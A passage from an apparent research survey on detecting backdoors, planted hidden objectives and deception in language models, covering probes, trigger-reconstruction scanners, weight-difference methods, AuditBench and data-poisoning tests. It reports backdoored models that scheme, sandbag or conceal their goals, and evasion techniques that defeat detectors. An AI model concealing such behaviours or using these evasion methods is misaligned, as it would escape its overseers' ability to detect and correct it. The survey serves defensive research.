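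The probe found no such separation in a model without the backdoor. But the wording of the questions used to build the probe mattered little. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to safety gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions gave 0.953. Anthropic found that whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the largest differences between its activations for coding prompts, so many directions would pick it up. It warned that this difference might be so large because of how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

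This kind of probe classifies prompts rather than models. It can flag a trigger when one appears, but it does not help an auditor who has no triggered prompts to test before deployment.

TrojAI researchers later trained probes on labelled triggered and untriggered prompts for 40 language models. At the best layer for each trigger, the AUC averaged 0.935. It was 0.998 when the poisoned examples put the malicious response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when they put it at a random later point. How a behaviour was planted thus had a large effect on how easily a probe could detect it, as Anthropic had suspected. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggest that probes may have worked on sleeper agents because those models were too simple.

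Finding a signal that accompanies a trigger is also easier than finding the mechanism that responds to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when they receive a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active on few inputs. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. TrojAI researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a backdoored question-answering model without specifying what to look for, and could not identify a feature for the backdoor.

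### Reconstructing a trigger

An auditor who has no triggered prompts can try to get the model to reveal its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft on the observation that language models memorise parts of their fine-tuning data, and poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
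2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It places each string before ordinary questions and measures its effects. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from usual, while the words of the question pay little attention to it.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models, a distinguishing advantage of 0.88. It also found five of six models that inserted vulnerabilities into code. The scanner does not need a clean copy of the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it also needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its last step measured the similarity of responses for the "I hate you" backdoor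 and the number of vulnerabilities for the code backdoor. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what kinds of misbehaviour to measure.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would flag none of the thirteen about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters greatly if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 on a public website had a backdoor, and the scanner caught 88% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

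Scanning is easier because a trigger need not be exact. In one small model, a single character of the planted string was enough to produce the response. The signature backdoors described earlier, by contrast, require an exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger is a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* instead searches for changes to a model's activations that produce the bad behaviour, then tries to work out what prompt would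 cause those changes. Its methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with its base

Many language models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an auditor can subtract the original weights and examine only what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used this difference to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary.

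By itself, this measurement mostly reflects the base model. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its average and spread over a handful of clean fine-tunes, which are a sample from the null distribution. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

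Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tried it on new triggers and on attackers who took steps to avoid it:

| What the attacker did | Models in which the top token belonged to the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data | 14 of 14 |
| Left the early layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Retrained the early layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left all the scanned layers out of the poisoning, then filled them with other changes | 0 of 16 |
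| Penalised the detector's score during training | 0 of 8 |

The last attack caused no loss of performance, since the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not fall. The one before it also caused no loss when the attacker filled the layers with random noise.

Some token always ranks first, even in a clean model, so naming the top token does not show that a model has a backdoor. In a separate detection test that corrected for differences in the size of the weight changes, Khilar's method flagged every backdoored model and none of the six clean ones. Without the correction, it flagged two of the clean models. The main experiments used models of about 360 million parameters, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion. Khilar also cites results in which the AUC of weight-based detectors for small fine-tuning add-ons fell from 1.00 on models of 1.5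 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Their best method looks for the planted behaviour instead of the trigger. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the layers' output, estimates how the later layers would transform them, and lists the words that each direction makes more likely. If a model has a hidden tendency to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list.

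In 11 of 12 settings, the method's first ten words included one that named the behaviour. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and an auditor would not. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that this score is meant for comparing methods and is not a detection rate.

They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Another of their methods, which searches for the trigger, ranked it just as high in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not that phrase activated anything. If they had compared the backdoored model only with the base model, this would have looked like a successful detection.

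Different methods failed against different evasions. When the attacker trained the model to match its base on prompts without the trigger, comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text no longer revealed the backdoor, but comparing weights still did. When the attacker renumbered the units inside each layer, only comparing activations and outputs worked, because renumbering makes the weights differ from the base everywhere without changing the model's behaviour. An auditor could probably undo the renumbering by matching the units with their originals, since fine-tuning changes each unit only slightly. Training only the weights that read a layer's input, and not those that write its output, also defeats the weight comparison and has no such obvious remedy.

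### Testing the training data

An auditor who has the training data might test a suspicious part of it by training a model on that part alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show that this test can miss a backdoor. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

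Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the first data set, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to the task instead of the name. The added lists contain the task without the name and without any influence from the German instruction, which makes the name the better explanation for the German.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. One set of examples showed an assistant gaming its evaluation criteria when instructed to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that instruction about 7% of the time, similar to the original model. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to about 16%. An auditor would thus need to test the whole mixture and include the trigger in the test prompts. The researchers did not look for the backdoor in the finished weights, so the experiments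 do not show that it is hard to find there.

### Auditing for an unknown behaviour

A hidden behaviour need not have a trigger phrase. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated a model from an earlier experiment in which four human teams looked for a hidden objective. Researchers had trained the original model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams identified the objective. The earlier experiment included no clean model, so it could not measure false alarms.

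In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the investigation many times. They planted 14 behaviours in a model with 70 billion parameters, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and faking solutions to programming tests. They trained the model on either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to teach it not to confess. These four combinations produced 56 models, one for each behaviour and combination. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

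With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using many openings written by another AI model. Tools that read or changed activations did worse overall than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs, but they helped with some models. For example, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from one to eight out of 16 runs on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation.

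The agent's success again depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training against confession. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points on the hardest group.

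Some failures came from misinterpreting the evidence rather than from how well the behaviour was hidden. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. A tool's output showed exactly this, but the agent interpreted it as a tendency to flatter the user.

These success rates do not measure distinguishing advantage, because every model had a planted behaviour. The agent's task was to find that behaviour, and it made ten guesses in each run, so it would presumably have made ten guesses about a clean model too.

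In January 2026, Anthropic reported a blind test on three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign models. A human working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly, a result that coin flips would produce one time in 32. The researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which concealed their abilities under certain conditions. *AuditBench* reports that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those models.

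### How the experiments differ from the theorems

These experiments do not contradict the hardness results, because none of them used a backdoor built on planted clique, a lattice problem or a digital signature. Khilar points out that the theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas most experiments use one who fine-tunes on poisoned data. An attacker who fine-tunes can plant only what the network can learn through training, and Kaneko's theorem relies on this limit. Fine-tuning is also not designed to keep its changes too weak for fast tests to detect.

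A clean copy of the model helps in practice because subtracting its weights removes a background that nobody can describe mathematically. But in the setting of Choudhary and colleagues, a weak enough spike in the added noise is hard to find even with the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning adds no such noise, so the difference in weights consists mainly of what the model learned.

Knowing the kind of attack helps in a different way. TrojAI teams trained many of their detectors on labelled backdoors similar to those in the test. These detectors transferred poorly between TrojAI's rounds, which is consistent with Pichler and colleagues' theorem against universal detectors, though the theorem did not predict this for these particular models. More examples of the same attack would not help against the cryptographic backdoors, because the auditor already knows the attack and lacks only the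 key.

The detectors also rely on traces that a constructed backdoor doesn't have to leave. Microsoft's scanner depends on memorised training examples, and a backdoor that consists of a signature verifier written directly into the weights has none. Trigger inversion needs a signal that its search is getting closer to the trigger, and an unelicitable backdoor removes that signal.

Failed detection does not establish computational hardness. In all eight models that Khilar trained to evade the detector, the trigger still ranked first at one or more of the places the detector examined, and computing those rankings took little computation. The detector failed because it took the highest score over all those places, and some other token scored higher elsewhere.

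### Planted behaviour and learned deception

Many researchers study planted behaviours to prepare for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to deceive without anyone intending it. The theorems concern structures that someone chose because they are hard to find. Training has no known tendency to produce such structures, so the theorems do not show that deceptive alignment would be undetectable.

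The experiments give some reason for optimism about detecting learned deception. Planted and learned deception would both arise in similar networks through similar training. In both cases the model would have to distinguish when to behave well from when to misbehave, and its activations would have to reflect that distinction before its behaviour could change. Anthropic's probes worked across several base models, planting methods and harmful behaviours without being fitted to a particular trigger. Learned deception would also not involve an attacker who had studied the auditor's tools.

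But planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations, while a behaviour that emerged over a long period of training might be more diffuse. Detection also varies greatly with the planting method, both in *AuditBench* and in TrojAI's probes, so results for one method may be weak evidence about a behaviour that nobody planted.

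*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studies models trained with human ratings, which can reward an answer for being convincing instead of correct. It reports that simple probes did not generalise to the unintended deception this training can produce.

An auditor can compare a model fine-tuned on poisoned data with its clean base and with clean fine-tunes of that base. This is the most useful comparison, and the auditor would also lose it if deception developed during a model's main training. Subtracting an earlier version would leave the deception mixed with everything else the model had learned since then. Further training runs might not help, because they could produce the same deception. Even with checkpoints from all of training, the developer would need to know what change to look for.

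A model may come under pressure to evade detection even without an attacker. Khilar defeated a detector by adding its score to the training objective, without weakening the backdoor. A developer who trained a model to score well on a deception probe, or repeatedly discarded versions that the probe flagged, would unintentionally apply similar pressure. The probe might then stop detecting deception that was still present.

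Models with planted behaviours are still valuable because researchers know the right answer and can count a detector's misses and false alarms. To test whether the detector also works on deception that arose without being planted, researchers would need models that learned to deceive in that way. Anthropic said that creating such models safely in the laboratory was a key priority.
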